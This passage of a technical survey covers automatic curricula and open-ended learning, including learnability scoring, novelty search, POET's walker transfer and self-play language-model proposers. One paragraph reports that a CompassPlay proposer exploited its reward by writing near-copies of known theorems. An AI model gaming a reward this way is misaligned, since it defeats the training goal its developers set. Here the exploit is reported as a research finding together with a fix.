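Rutherford and colleagues have the solver play 5,000 random levels, then store the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Training draws half of its levels from this store and half at random, and they rebuild the store after every 50 updates. This beat the regret-based methods in four domains, including on the levels where each method's solver did worst. The extra play added little time because the simulators ran on fast parallel hardware. On a slow simulator, measuring thousands of success rates could take longer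 than the training it improves.

Success rates can also hide progress. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of simulated soldiers in the game StarCraft that won none of its matches, so by learnability the task was worthless. Video showed that the team had found a good strategy and gained a clear advantage in numbers, but then panicked and lost to a single enemy. The paper's system gave such videos to a model that can interpret them, and here the model chose to continue with the same task. The win rate then rose to about 80%. This is one selected example, but any rule based only on wins and losses would have missed the team's progress.

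*TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2026) tracks how much the solver's predicted return for each goal has varied over recent training, and gives more practice to goals whose predictions are changing. This can separate goals where the solver is improving from those where it has been stuck for a long time, which a fixed rule based on current success can't do. The method again relies on predictions, though averaging over time should remove some of the noise.

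### Evolved mathematics problems

Röpke and colleagues use learnability to decide which mathematics problems a language model should train on. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both solves the problems and writes new ones by changing old ones. The system starts from a set of school-level word problems and sorts them by setting, such as professional or recreational. A new problem enters the archive only if it has higher learnability than the problem it would replace, so the system needs no fixed threshold.

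One of their examples asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 72 miles wide, if it covers 9 miles every 256 minutes. The answer is 2,048 minutes. The model can alter the problem in three ways:

- It can change the setting, turning the city into a scientific test field. The answer stays the same.
- It can add an irrelevant sentence, here one about the fog creeping over rooftops. The answer again stays the same.
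- It can change the mathematics and work out a new answer. In the altered problem, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows uniformly to half that speed by the far edge. The model's answer is 384 minutes.

To score a problem, the system has the model try it K times and takes the share of correct answers, p̂, as the success rate. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is only (K − 1)/K of the true value, so Röpke and colleagues multiply it by K/(K − 1). Two correct answers out of eight give 0.25 × 0.75 × 8/7, or about 0.21. The corrected score is right on average but can still be wrong for a particular problem. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, it will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the problem will score 0 even though it might have been useful.

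Röpke and colleagues point out that malformed and unsolvable problems also score low, because the model almost never matches the stored answer. Ambiguous problems are harder to catch. The answer of 384 minutes is right if the fog slows steadily over time, but the crossing takes about 399 minutes if it slows steadily with distance. A model that gave each answer half the time would have a success rate of 0.5, which would give the problem the highest possible learnability.

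To limit errors that build up as one altered problem becomes the parent of the next, the system also chooses heavily altered problems less often as parents, periodically replaces a small part of the archive with original problems, and rejects new versions whose wording is too close to the parent's. Training on the evolved problems gave substantially better results than either ordinary reinforcement learning or a curriculum that only selected among existing problems.

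### Rewarding what the solver learns

Two tasks with the same success rate can be worth very different amounts. A solver might get both a string-reversal puzzle and an arithmetic puzzle right three times in eight, but only one of them may help with the skills that people want it to gain. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for this difference. It first considers how much one small training step on a task x would reduce the solver's error on a set of reference problems:

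L(θ) − L(θ − η·g(x)) ≈ η ⟨g(x), g_ref⟩.

θ stands for the solver's parameters, L is its error on the reference problems, and η is the step size. The gradient g(x) is the direction in which the error on x rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way, and g_ref is the corresponding gradient for the reference problems. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. A task could therefore raise the inner product just by having a long gradient. To prevent that, *CompassPlay* uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 to 1, so the proposer's reward depends on the direction a task moves the solver, not how far. In single runs that differed only in this choice, accuracy on coding tests was 58.3% with the cosine and 56.0% with the inner product.

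A task can still earn the reward only if the solver sometimes gets it right. In the main experiment, the proposer and solver practised on Python tasks as in *Absolute Zero*, and the reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The method averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the difficulty reward. A single run that gave the proposer no reward of its own reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward had no measurable benefit there.

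The new reward's lead shrinks when both rewards get equal computing time. A full run with the new reward took 95 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. After 69 hours of each, the lead was 1.0 percentage points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Someone also has to supply the reference problems, and so in effect chooses what the learner gets better at, which suits a developer with a goal in mind better than an open-ended learner.

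SOAR takes a more direct approach. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement. This measures how much the solver learns from the group, but each round needs many extra training runs. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay*, 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours and the final results were far worse. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in several ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how good the idea is.

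Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, reward a proposer for the structure of the optimisation problems it writes, such as planning production under limits on materials. Existing optimisation software checks the problems. The reward is higher for problems with many active variables and with constraints that share variables. After each round, the method updates its target for this structure using the problems that the solver found moderately difficult. In their tests, this worked better than a reward based on success rate alone, although success rates still determine which problems count as moderately difficult.

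### Signs of a bad rule in the logs

For POET, it is useful to log each course's score on entry, its later scores, and whether its walker solved it before removal. If the lower limit is too low, many courses will leave the population unsolved. If it is too high, walkers will solve most new courses within a few rounds and difficulty will barely rise. If nearly every child course fails the same limit, the mutations are probably too large or too small for the current walkers.

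A builder can routinely check a rule for prioritising tasks by making the comparison that Rutherford and colleagues made. The builder runs the current solver several times on each task in a sample of the stored tasks, then plots each task's priority against the solver's success rate on it. If priority is highest where the success rate is near 1, the rule is wasting training on tasks the solver has already mastered. A rising average reward is weaker evidence that the rule works, because a solver that keeps practising mastered tasks also earns high rewards.

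Proposers can also learn to exploit a rule, as *CompassPlay* reports from its experiments with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These experiments used no outside reference problems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one, and the reference gradient came from the proof of the original. Repeating the original was therefore an easy way to get a high reward. By round 75, 96% of the proposed theorems that qualified for reward were near-copies, measured by shared words and symbols, and many differed from the original only in their names. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

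Multiplying the reward by a factor that falls to 0 for an exact copy brought the copy rate below 0.5%. With this combined reward, the solver proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using about 40% less computing. By round 150, its lead was only 21 theorems (2,031 to 2,010), and each method was run only once. Rewarding difference from the original, without the gradient comparison, also eliminated copying, but over most of the run the solver proved about 8 fewer theorems on average than with the difficulty reward, compared with about 14 more for the combined reward.

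## Telling a new kind of task from a repeat

Changing the names in a theorem doesn't change how hard it is to prove, so a rule based only on the solver's success rate can't tell the renamed theorem from the original. A system also needs a measure of novelty, defined as the distance between a new task and the stored ones under a stated metric. Many such measures come from novelty search, which was designed to compare solutions rather than tasks.

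### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, began with a weakness of goals. If a search rewards solvers for getting closer to a goal, it can trap them in a dead end, because the real route may first lead away. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive. They proposed ignoring it and rewarding each solver only for behaving unlike earlier ones. This takes three ingredients:

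- **A behaviour description.** This is a short list of numbers recording what the solver did. For a robot in a maze, they used the position where it stopped.
- **An archive.** It stores past behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. A behaviour enters if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which rises when too many get in and falls when none do.
- **A novelty score.** This is the mean distance from the new behaviour to its nearest neighbours:

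ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Novelty is the average distance from the new behaviour x to μ₁ to μₖ, the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the novelty would be 4. A robot that stops where no robot has stopped before scores higher than one that stops in a corner where many already have.

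They tested the method on two simulated mazes with dead ends near the goal. The robot had six distance sensors, four sensors showing the direction of the goal, and two outputs for turning and moving. NEAT, the algorithm that later produced Enhanced POET's landscapes, evolved the controlling networks with the same settings in every version except for the reward. One version rewarded stopping close to the goal, another rewarded novelty, and a control gave out random scores. Each run allowed 250,000 attempts.

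| Reward | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, a third as many as a search that rewarded robots for getting close to the goal. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than rewarding robots at random.

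Novelty search might suit mazes unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, also tested it on a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional simulation. Rewarding distance tends to favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible. Under novelty search, once the robots have tried a few ways of falling, they can only do something new by staying upright for longer. Over 50 runs, the best robots walked 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with a reward for distance.

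The search's success depends on how the robot's behaviour is described. In the harder maze, recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only its final one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and recording only the robot's final square made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Recording only the robot's final distance from the goal cut the number of successful runs to 11 of 40. Under that description, robots in opposite parts of the maze count as identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can discard a useful position as a repeat. A coarse description can still work if it distinguishes distant places.

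### Wandering, and two remedies

A search for novelty alone might wander forever, because there are endless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley raised this objection in 2008 and answered that most problems limit what a solver can do. In a maze, for example, a robot can only stop somewhere inside the maze, and many different networks can steer it to the same spot. NEAT, which evolves the networks, also starts with small ones and adds to them gradually, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

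In 2011 Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so a robot could score well on novelty just by driving out of the maze in a slightly new direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Novelty search therefore works poorly when nothing limits the possible behaviours, but rewarding closeness to the goal did no better.

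One remedy, which Lehman and Stanley suggest for domains without natural limits, is to reward novelty only in solvers that meet a basic requirement, called a minimal criterion. In the open maze, solvers might have to stop inside the original walls. POET's admission test applies this kind of requirement to courses.

The other remedy is to look for quality as well as difference. *Quality Diversity* (2016) starts from the observation that natural evolution spreads into many niches while improving organisms within each one. A quality-diversity algorithm groups solutions by behaviour and keeps the best in each group, so a hopping robot competes with other hoppers and not with the fastest runner. This addresses another weakness of pure novelty search, which does not reward improving a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley cite a replication of their maze experiment in which novelty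 alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

Wang and colleagues note that quality-diversity methods have helped robots recover quickly from damage but don't keep inventing new problems. POET can be seen as an extension of these methods in which each course is a niche and the program keeps adding niches. It therefore needs a way to measure how different two courses are.

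### What a hand-made distance leaves out

The original POET compared courses by their settings, so a course could be novel only in ways POET's designers had listed. Wang and colleagues argue that any such fixed list limits a system to possibilities someone thought of beforehand.

The problem gets worse as the courses become more varied. Suppose a designer describes the landscapes drawn by Enhanced POET's networks by their roughness and total height. A flight of steps and a row of spikes might get the same two numbers, and POET would treat the second as a repeat even if it required a different way of walking. The opposite error is also possible. Gaps of 9 and 10 have different measurements, but if no walker can cross either, the difference doesn't matter to the learner.

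A program can also learn the description from data. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) compresses data about a robot's behaviour into a few numbers, which a quality-diversity algorithm uses to sort the behaviours. In two experiments, the robots found behaviours similar to those found with hand-made descriptions, and significantly more varied than those found by earlier methods that also worked without hand-made descriptions. The designer no longer has to list the features to compare, but compression keeps whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what matters for learning.

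### Describing a course by how it ranks the walkers

Enhanced POET's answer is to describe a course by its effect on the walkers. If a new course puts them in a different order from best to worst, it probably requires a different skill. Wang and colleagues call this description PATA-EC, short for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization. It works as follows:

1. **Evaluate.** Run every walker on the course, including those from courses that POET has retired, and record the scores.
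2. **Clip.** Raise scores below a lower limit to that limit, and reduce scores above an upper limit to that one. A very low score just means that the walker failed, and a very high one that it has mastered the course.
3. **Rank.** Replace the scores with ranks, and scale these evenly so that the worst walker gets −0.5 and the best gets 0.5.
4. **Compare.** Take the Euclidean distance between two courses' lists of scaled ranks, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

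A course's novelty is then its mean distance to its five nearest neighbours among current and retired courses, as in novelty search.

The scores below are invented. They all lie between 50 and 300, POET's admission limits, so clipping to those limits would not change them. The scaled ranks are in brackets.

| Walker | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 (0.5) | 100 (−0.5) | 180 (0.5) | 220 (0.25) |
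| B | 240 (0.25) | 150 (−0.25) | 150 (0.25) | 190 (0) |
| C | 200 (0) | 200 (0) | 120 (0) | 160 (−0.25) |
| D | 150 (−0.25) | 240 (0.25) | 90 (−0.25) | 110 (−0.5) |
| E | 100 (−0.5) | 280 (0.5) | 60 (−0.5) | 250 (0.5) |
| Distance from course 1 | | 1.58 | 0 | 1.12 |

Course 2 reverses the order of the walkers. The differences in scaled rank are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their squares add up to 2.5, so the distance is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58, which is the largest possible with five walkers. Course 4 resembles an example that Wang and colleagues give. Walker E keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground and puts it last, but the same gait puts it first on a course with high stumps. Every other walker drops one place, and the distance is 1.12.

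Course 3 is harder for every walker, but their order stays the same, so its distance from course 1 is 0. POET would treat it as a repeat, even though a harder version of a familiar course may be what a walker needs to practise next. The distance deliberately leaves out difficulty because the admission test handles it separately.

Ranks ignore the size of score differences, so scores of 202, 201, 200, 199 and 198 on one course and the reverse on another would also give a distance of 1.58. Differences this small could be due to chance, so a course could look new when it isn't. If a new obstacle defeats every walker equally badly, their clipped scores are all the same and there is nothing to rank. The method also needs a varied population. Enhanced POET has one, because its walkers do well mainly on their own courses and often poorly on others, including easier ones. A system that trains a single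 solver, as *Absolute Zero* does, has no population to rank.

To measure how much extra computation the ranking method needs, Wang and colleagues took the original POET with its five settings and changed only the distance. The new distance led to equally varied and difficult courses but took 82.4% more training steps, with a margin of about 7 points. They consider this a good result because the original distance was designed for exactly these courses and is probably close to the best possible. The ranking method also works where nobody has a good hand-made distance, as with landscapes drawn by networks.

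As a further check, the researchers picked twelve landscapes from one run, each time adding the one furthest from those already picked. The twelve differ in overall shape and fine detail. This suggests that the distance tracks differences people can see, though they judged this by eye.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

None of these distances shows whether a difference matters. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search can continue long after it has solved a maze, evolving ever more complex networks that stop the robot at slightly different points. Each stopping point counts as new, but a person watching would soon lose interest.

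*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by combining two signals. It estimates learning progress, or how quickly the agent's success on each task is changing. It also gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be interesting to learn next. Training then favours tasks that do well on both. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, writes its tasks as code.

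Their experiment with Crafter, a simple survival game, shows most clearly why the second signal is needed. They padded the list of tasks with minor variations, such as collecting a different number of the same item, and with tasks that were far too hard. An agent guided only by learning progress avoids the tasks that are too hard, but it can still spend much of its training on the variations because it does make progress on them. The agent that also used the language model's judgements learned more than agents trained on learning progress alone or on randomly chosen tasks. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise padding, but weaker evidence that it can spot a valuable new task, because the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as padding.

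OMNI's judgements of what is interesting come from text that people wrote, so the system inherits human taste. The strongest reason to worry about this is that a filter that rejects whatever people find dull may reject stepping stones whose value nobody can see yet. Few people, for example, would have picked Picbreeder's alien face as a step towards a car. Ranking the walkers avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the course.

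OMNI's use of human taste as a filter is reasonable for a system meant to learn useful things, because most builders want skills that people value. It is a worse choice for a system meant to make discoveries people would not have thought to look for.

The judgements also depend on which language model makes them. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 instructions each without examples. Different models concentrated on very different subjects, which the researchers attributed to the models' original training. The experiment measured what models write, not what they judge interesting, but the same training shapes both.

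### Proposers that repeat themselves

Yu and colleagues measured the variety of these instructions with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. A thousand copies of one question would score 1. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the other models scored lower. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of human-written examples raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0.

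Training can further narrow the range of problems a proposer writes, because it rewards whatever has worked before. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studies this in R-Zero, a self-play system in which one language model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The solver answers each problem ten times. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and zero when that share falls outside 0.3 to 0.7. R-Zero also penalises problems that share too many word sequences with others in the same batch. Dineen and colleagues ran the system for five rounds, starting from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

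The proposer stagnated between the first and second rounds. The solver's average agreement on new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger one, so most of the new problems were too easy. The Vendi score, the randomness of the proposer's choices and an estimate of how much the solver could learn from the questions also changed between those rounds, then levelled off.

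Two common measures of diversity stayed flat throughout and gave no warning. One was the overlap in wording between questions. The other represented each question's meaning numerically and measured the share of questions that lay more than a set distance from every question in earlier rounds. This second measure is close to novelty search with k = 1 because it compares each question only with its nearest neighbour, so it can stay steady while the set as a whole settles into a few types.

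Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, forces the proposer to vary its wording. Before each batch, the program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens (words and pieces of words), except those needed for formatting. The proposer can't settle on a fixed template because some of the template's words will probably be blocked in the next batch. Without dropout, a proposer wrote a problem about how many batches a baker needs for 60 cookies, given five trays that hold 12 each. With 25% of tokens blocked, a proposer wrote a problem on the same theme in which half of 120 baked goods are sugar cookies, four-fifths of the rest are oat cakes, and the solver has to find how many are granola bars.

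With 25% blocked, the overlap in wording roughly halved and the Vendi score rose by about 15. The benefit to the solver depended on model size. The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds, along with the proposer's output in the last round. GPT-4.1 mini, a separate model, judged which answers were correct.

| Model size | Tokens blocked | Solver's score | Problems of suitable difficulty | Of these, with a correct answer |
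|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | none | 38.3% | 946 | 275 |
| 4 billion | 25% | 36.5% | 1,222 | 269 |
| 8 billion | none | 39.4% | 510 | 163 |
| 8 billion | 25% | 43.8% | 1,408 | 325 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points, mostly on small sets of competition problems where scores vary a lot between runs. The smaller model lost 1.8 points, though it gained 1.0 with only 15% blocked. Without blocking, self-play barely helped the larger model, which scored 38.9% before any training.

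The number of correct problems doubled for the larger model and hardly changed for the smaller one. The scores followed the same pattern, so some of the gain may come from having more usable problems rather than from variety. To test the effect of the problems' content separately from the rest of the loop, the researchers trained fresh copies of the smaller model only on problems whose answers another model had confirmed. The copy trained on the blocked proposer's problems scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the copy trained on the ordinary proposer's problems.

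Blocking produces more wrong answers. In the last round, 32.4% of the larger proposer's answers were correct with blocking and 38.0% without. Both figures are low because R-Zero has no outside check. The ordinary proposer had started at 81.4%. Blocking also lowered the solver's score by 1.4 points when the larger model wrote problems for the smaller one.

Making the proposer's choices more random also failed, because at a setting high enough to matter, the proposer could no longer fill a batch with valid problems. Stagnation sets in after a single round, so Dineen and colleagues suggest that a later remedy may come too late. R-Zero already checks how many of its problems fall within the difficulty range, so a low share is a warning sign that needs no extra measurement. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell within the range, compared with 17.6% when it used vocabulary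 dropout.

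## Solving tasks and moving solutions between them

Varied courses are useful only if the walkers learn to cross them. Wang and colleagues attribute POET's success on the hardest courses it solved to transfer, the copying of walkers between courses, and they ran several control experiments to support this claim.

### One step of evolution strategies

POET's training method, evolution strategies (ES), uses only the total score of each attempt and needs no information about which movements earned it. The walker's network has two hidden layers of 40 units, which gives it about 2,800 adjustable numbers. Let θ be the list of these numbers and E(θ) the score of a walker that uses them. ES tries to raise the average score of the networks close to θ:

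J(θ) = average of E(θ + σε).

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ sets how far the altered copies stray from θ. ES estimates the slope of J from n such copies:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/(nσ)) · [E(θ + σε₁)·ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)·εₙ].

The formula weights each random change by the score it led to, so changes that led to high scores outweigh the others. One training step goes as follows:

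1. Draw 512 random changes, ε₁ to ε₅₁₂.
2. Apply each change to a copy of the walker, run the copy on the course and record its score.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate the sum.
4. Work out the sum, multiply it by the learning rate α and add the result to θ.

Suppose a walker had only one parameter and ES made two copies, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The copy with ε = 1 scores 100, and the copy with ε = −1 scores 60. Their scaled ranks are 0.5 and −0.5, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 5, and multiplying by α gives 0.05, so the parameter moves halfway towards the better copy. In practice, a standard optimiser called Adam also adjusts the step size for each parameter.

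This method can only find improvements that a small random change can reach, so walkers trained directly on hard courses ended up standing still. In front of a wide gap, nearly every altered copy either stands still too or falls in, so the next update makes the walker more cautious.

POET starts with σ at 0.1 and shrinks it by 0.1% per step until it reaches 0.01, which takes about 2,300 steps. The learning rate shrinks more slowly. Whenever a course receives a new walker, POET resets both to their starting values, so the search is wide again.

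### The main loop and the transfer rule

In every iteration of its main loop, POET gives each walker one ES step on the walker's own course. It also periodically attempts transfers and, less often, mutates courses and admits new ones. Enhanced POET attempts transfers every 25 iterations and mutates courses every 150. The walkers don't interact during training, so many processors can share the work.

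In a transfer round, POET looks for a better walker for every active course by testing each of the other active walkers there in two ways. In a direct transfer, the walker runs the course without further training. In a proposal transfer, it first gets one ES step on the new course. With 20 active courses, each course therefore has 38 candidates. If the best candidate scores higher than the course's current walker, POET replaces the current walker with a copy of that candidate, and the original stays on its own course.

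The extra training step adds a lot of computation to transfer. One round of transfer with 20 courses needs 20 × 19 = 380 ES steps, while an ordinary iteration needs 20. Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 replacement attempts in up to 25,200 iterations, or one round roughly every 26 iterations. Based on these figures, transfer used about two-fifths of all ES steps.

A rival replaced the incumbent in 49% to 54% of these attempts. Wang and colleagues first took this as a sign that transfer is pervasive and often valuable, but in their Enhanced POET paper they wrote that such a high rate suggested many false positives. A walker's score fluctuates between training steps, and the incumbent has to beat 38 rivals on its latest score alone. If all 39 walkers were equally good and only luck separated their scores, the incumbent would lose 38 times out of 39.

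Wang and colleagues therefore made the rule stricter in Enhanced POET. A candidate must now beat a threshold, the highest of the incumbent's last five scores, without training. If it does, it gets the ES step and must beat the threshold again. The table shows invented cases in which the incumbent's last five scores are 180, 210, 195, 205 and 190, so the latest score is 190 and the threshold is 210.

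| Candidate | Score without training | Score after one step | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 205 | beats the incumbent | rejected, no step needed |
| B | 150 | 230 | beats the incumbent | rejected, no step needed |
| C | 215 | 225 | beats the incumbent | beats the incumbent |

The new rule helps with candidate A, whose lead over the incumbent could easily be luck. The rule's drawback is that candidate B never gets the one step of practice that would have made it the best of the three.

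In tests on the original five settings, Enhanced POET's rule produced courses as varied and difficult as before with 79.7% (±1.7 points) of the ES steps. The share of attempts that replaced the incumbent fell from 50% to 22%. That is close to the 17.9% in Innovation Engines, an earlier algorithm that evolves pictures for many categories at once and moves them between categories. Dropping the training step gave poor results, so a few candidates like C seem to need training before POET can measure how promising they are.

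### A walker that learned to stand up

One transfer in the original experiments shows how a harder course can help with an easier one. On the first, flat course, a walker learned to drag itself forward in a crouch. This gait solved the course, and no small change improved on it.

At iteration 400, POET mutated the flat course into one with small stumps and placed a copy of the crouching walker on it. The copy often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tested the jumping walker on the flat course. It beat the walker there, which still crouched, so POET copied it back to that course. The transferred walker kept improving its upright gait, which was faster and wasted less energy on friction than crouching.

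To check whether the crouching walker would have stood up by itself, Wang and colleagues trained it on the flat course for 3,000 iterations with transfer turned off. Its gait hardly changed and it scored 309, compared with 349 for the upright walker. The stumps are an unusually clear example of a stepping stone, because few people would expect them to help with walking on flat ground. But this is a single case that the researchers picked, and both walkers scored far above the 230 needed to solve the course.

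Most transfers seem less surprising. Wang and colleagues drew one round of transfers on a family tree of Enhanced POET's courses. Most of the successful transfers were between similar courses, and only some went to distant parts of the tree.

### Could simpler training cross the same courses?

Wang and colleagues first tried ES alone on three courses, each with a single type of obstacle. Its best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Each attempt had up to 16,000 steps, twice as many as earlier work had used for a similar walker. On two more courses, a steep staircase and a mix of gaps and stumps, the best scores were 24.0 and 19.2. POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all five courses.

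A fairer baseline for POET is the direct-path curriculum, in which a walker starts on flat ground. When it scores 200, it moves to a slightly harder course, where each setting has either stayed the same or risen by one mutation step towards its value in the target course. Each attempt had as many ES steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors.

The targets combined gaps, stumps and rough ground. Wang and colleagues sorted them by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. They called a course "challenging" if it met one condition, "very challenging" if it met two, and "extremely challenging" if it met all three. The standard hard version of this walking task has stumps of 2, gaps of 3 and roughness of 1. The researchers drew two courses of each class from each of three POET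 runs and ran the curriculum five times on each of the 18. The curriculum could often solve challenging courses, but it fell short on very challenging ones and further short on extremely challenging ones.

The researchers repeated the test for Enhanced POET with a second learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because a failure of ES alone might only mean that ES is a weak learner. Unlike ES, PPO learns from the reward at each moment of an attempt, and it trains a second output that predicts future reward. The researchers split each of five runs into early, middle and late parts, and from the courses solved in each part they took the one on which walkers had started with the lowest score. They trained walkers on these 15 targets either directly or through a curriculum that starts with the landscape flattened and raises it to full height in steps of 2%. With two algorithms,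 two training schemes and five repeats of each combination, there were 300 training runs.

Both algorithms solved targets from early in the runs. On targets from the middle and late parts, they did significantly worse than POET, and direct training never solved a late target. The researchers tuned PPO's settings on three of the targets, so it had a fair chance. POET's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a flaw specific to ES.

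### What happens without transfer

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of transfer by running the original POET three more times with every transfer disabled. New courses still appeared, and each walker still trained on its own course. None of these runs solved an extremely challenging course, while all three ordinary runs did.

The researchers also measured how much of the task space each version covered. They drew 3,000 random courses, 1,000 from each class, and found the distance from each one to the nearest course the system had solved. Distances were significantly shorter with transfer (p < 10⁻¹⁵). This test is better than the others in one respect, because the 3,000 courses didn't come from POET's own list of successes. But the p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from comparing sampled courses, which can't show how much the results vary from one run to the next.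 There were only three runs of each version.

Disabling transfer also removes a reset and some training. A course that receives a new walker has its σ and learning rate reset, so some of the benefit of transfer could come from searching widely again and not from the new walker's skills. Transfer also includes a lot of extra training, so a run without it does fewer ES steps in the same number of iterations. A better control would reset σ and the learning rate on the same schedule without moving any walkers, and use the saved steps for training.

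### Weak points in the comparison with other methods

The tests of ES, PPO and the curricula used only courses that POET had already solved, so POET's success rate was 100% before the comparison began. If the targets had instead been courses that another method had solved, POET might have failed on many of them. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They argue that some analysis after the fact is unavoidable, because an open-ended system isn't trying to reach any particular course. That's a fair reason for starting from POET's courses, but tests chosen this way show only that POET solves some courses that simple training doesn't. They don't show that POET is better at solving hard courses in general.

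The curricula were also simple. Both followed a single path towards the target, advanced at a fixed score and never went back for more practice. Unlike methods based on regret or learning progress, neither adapted to what the walker found difficult. Wang and colleagues conclude that designing a single path often fails, and their evidence supports this for paths like these. They did not test whether a good adaptive curriculum would fail.

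Equal budgets are also hard to define. The controls for Enhanced POET received as much simulation time as POET spent on the target's ancestors and on transfer attempts into them. This excludes the training that walkers from other branches received before they moved in. If POET's success on a course depends on skills learned elsewhere, the budget should include part of the compute used to learn them. Someone who wanted to solve only one particular course would need the compute for the whole run, which for the original POET was about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. But that run also produces solutions to many other courses, so the compute is more reasonable for someone who wants a collection.

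The strongest evidence is for the narrow claim that ES and PPO get stuck when they start from scratch on these courses, which held for five independent runs of Enhanced POET. The evidence for transfer comes from three runs with it and three without, on one kind of obstacle course. The effect is still sizeable, and I would expect it to survive a better control, but its size is uncertain.

### One walker for each course

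Even when POET succeeds, it doesn't produce a walker that can cross obstacle courses in general. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses solved in one run of Enhanced POET and tested each course's walker on all of them. Every walker crossed its own course, but most did badly on courses created much later and had limited success even on earlier ones, which were usually easier. They found no walker that could cross all or most of the courses.

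Because POET keeps each course's random seed, a walker training on a course always meets the same arrangement of obstacles. It may be learning only that arrangement, and could then fail on a new course generated with the same settings. Using the walkers on new courses would also require a way to choose the right one.

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used ACCEL, a regret-based method, to train a single walker on similar terrain. Because one network trains on all the courses, whatever it learns on one is available on every other, and there are no solutions to transfer between courses. However, the network can lose an old skill while learning a new one. POET avoids this problem by giving each course its own walker.

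In the closest comparison with POET, the ACCEL researchers used POET's settings for gaps, stumps and roughness, and trained ten walkers with PPO. As training went on, a growing share of ACCEL's stored courses met POET's definition of extremely challenging. The researchers then tested the walkers on courses newly generated for each attempt. The table gives the percentage solved by ACCEL, Prioritised Level Replay and ALP-GMM, all of which train a single walker in each run. ALP-GMM chooses settings according to the walker's recent performance.

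| Test courses | ACCEL | Prioritised Level Replay | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps only | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| Gaps only | 61% | 20% | 58% |
| Rough ground only | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| Stairs (never seen in training) | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Standard hard course | 65% | 21% | 20% |
| Extremely challenging courses | 12% | 1% | 2% |

ACCEL's walker is much more general than those of the other two methods, but it fails 88% of extremely challenging courses, so it hasn't mastered them. Storing such courses also doesn't mean the walker can solve them.

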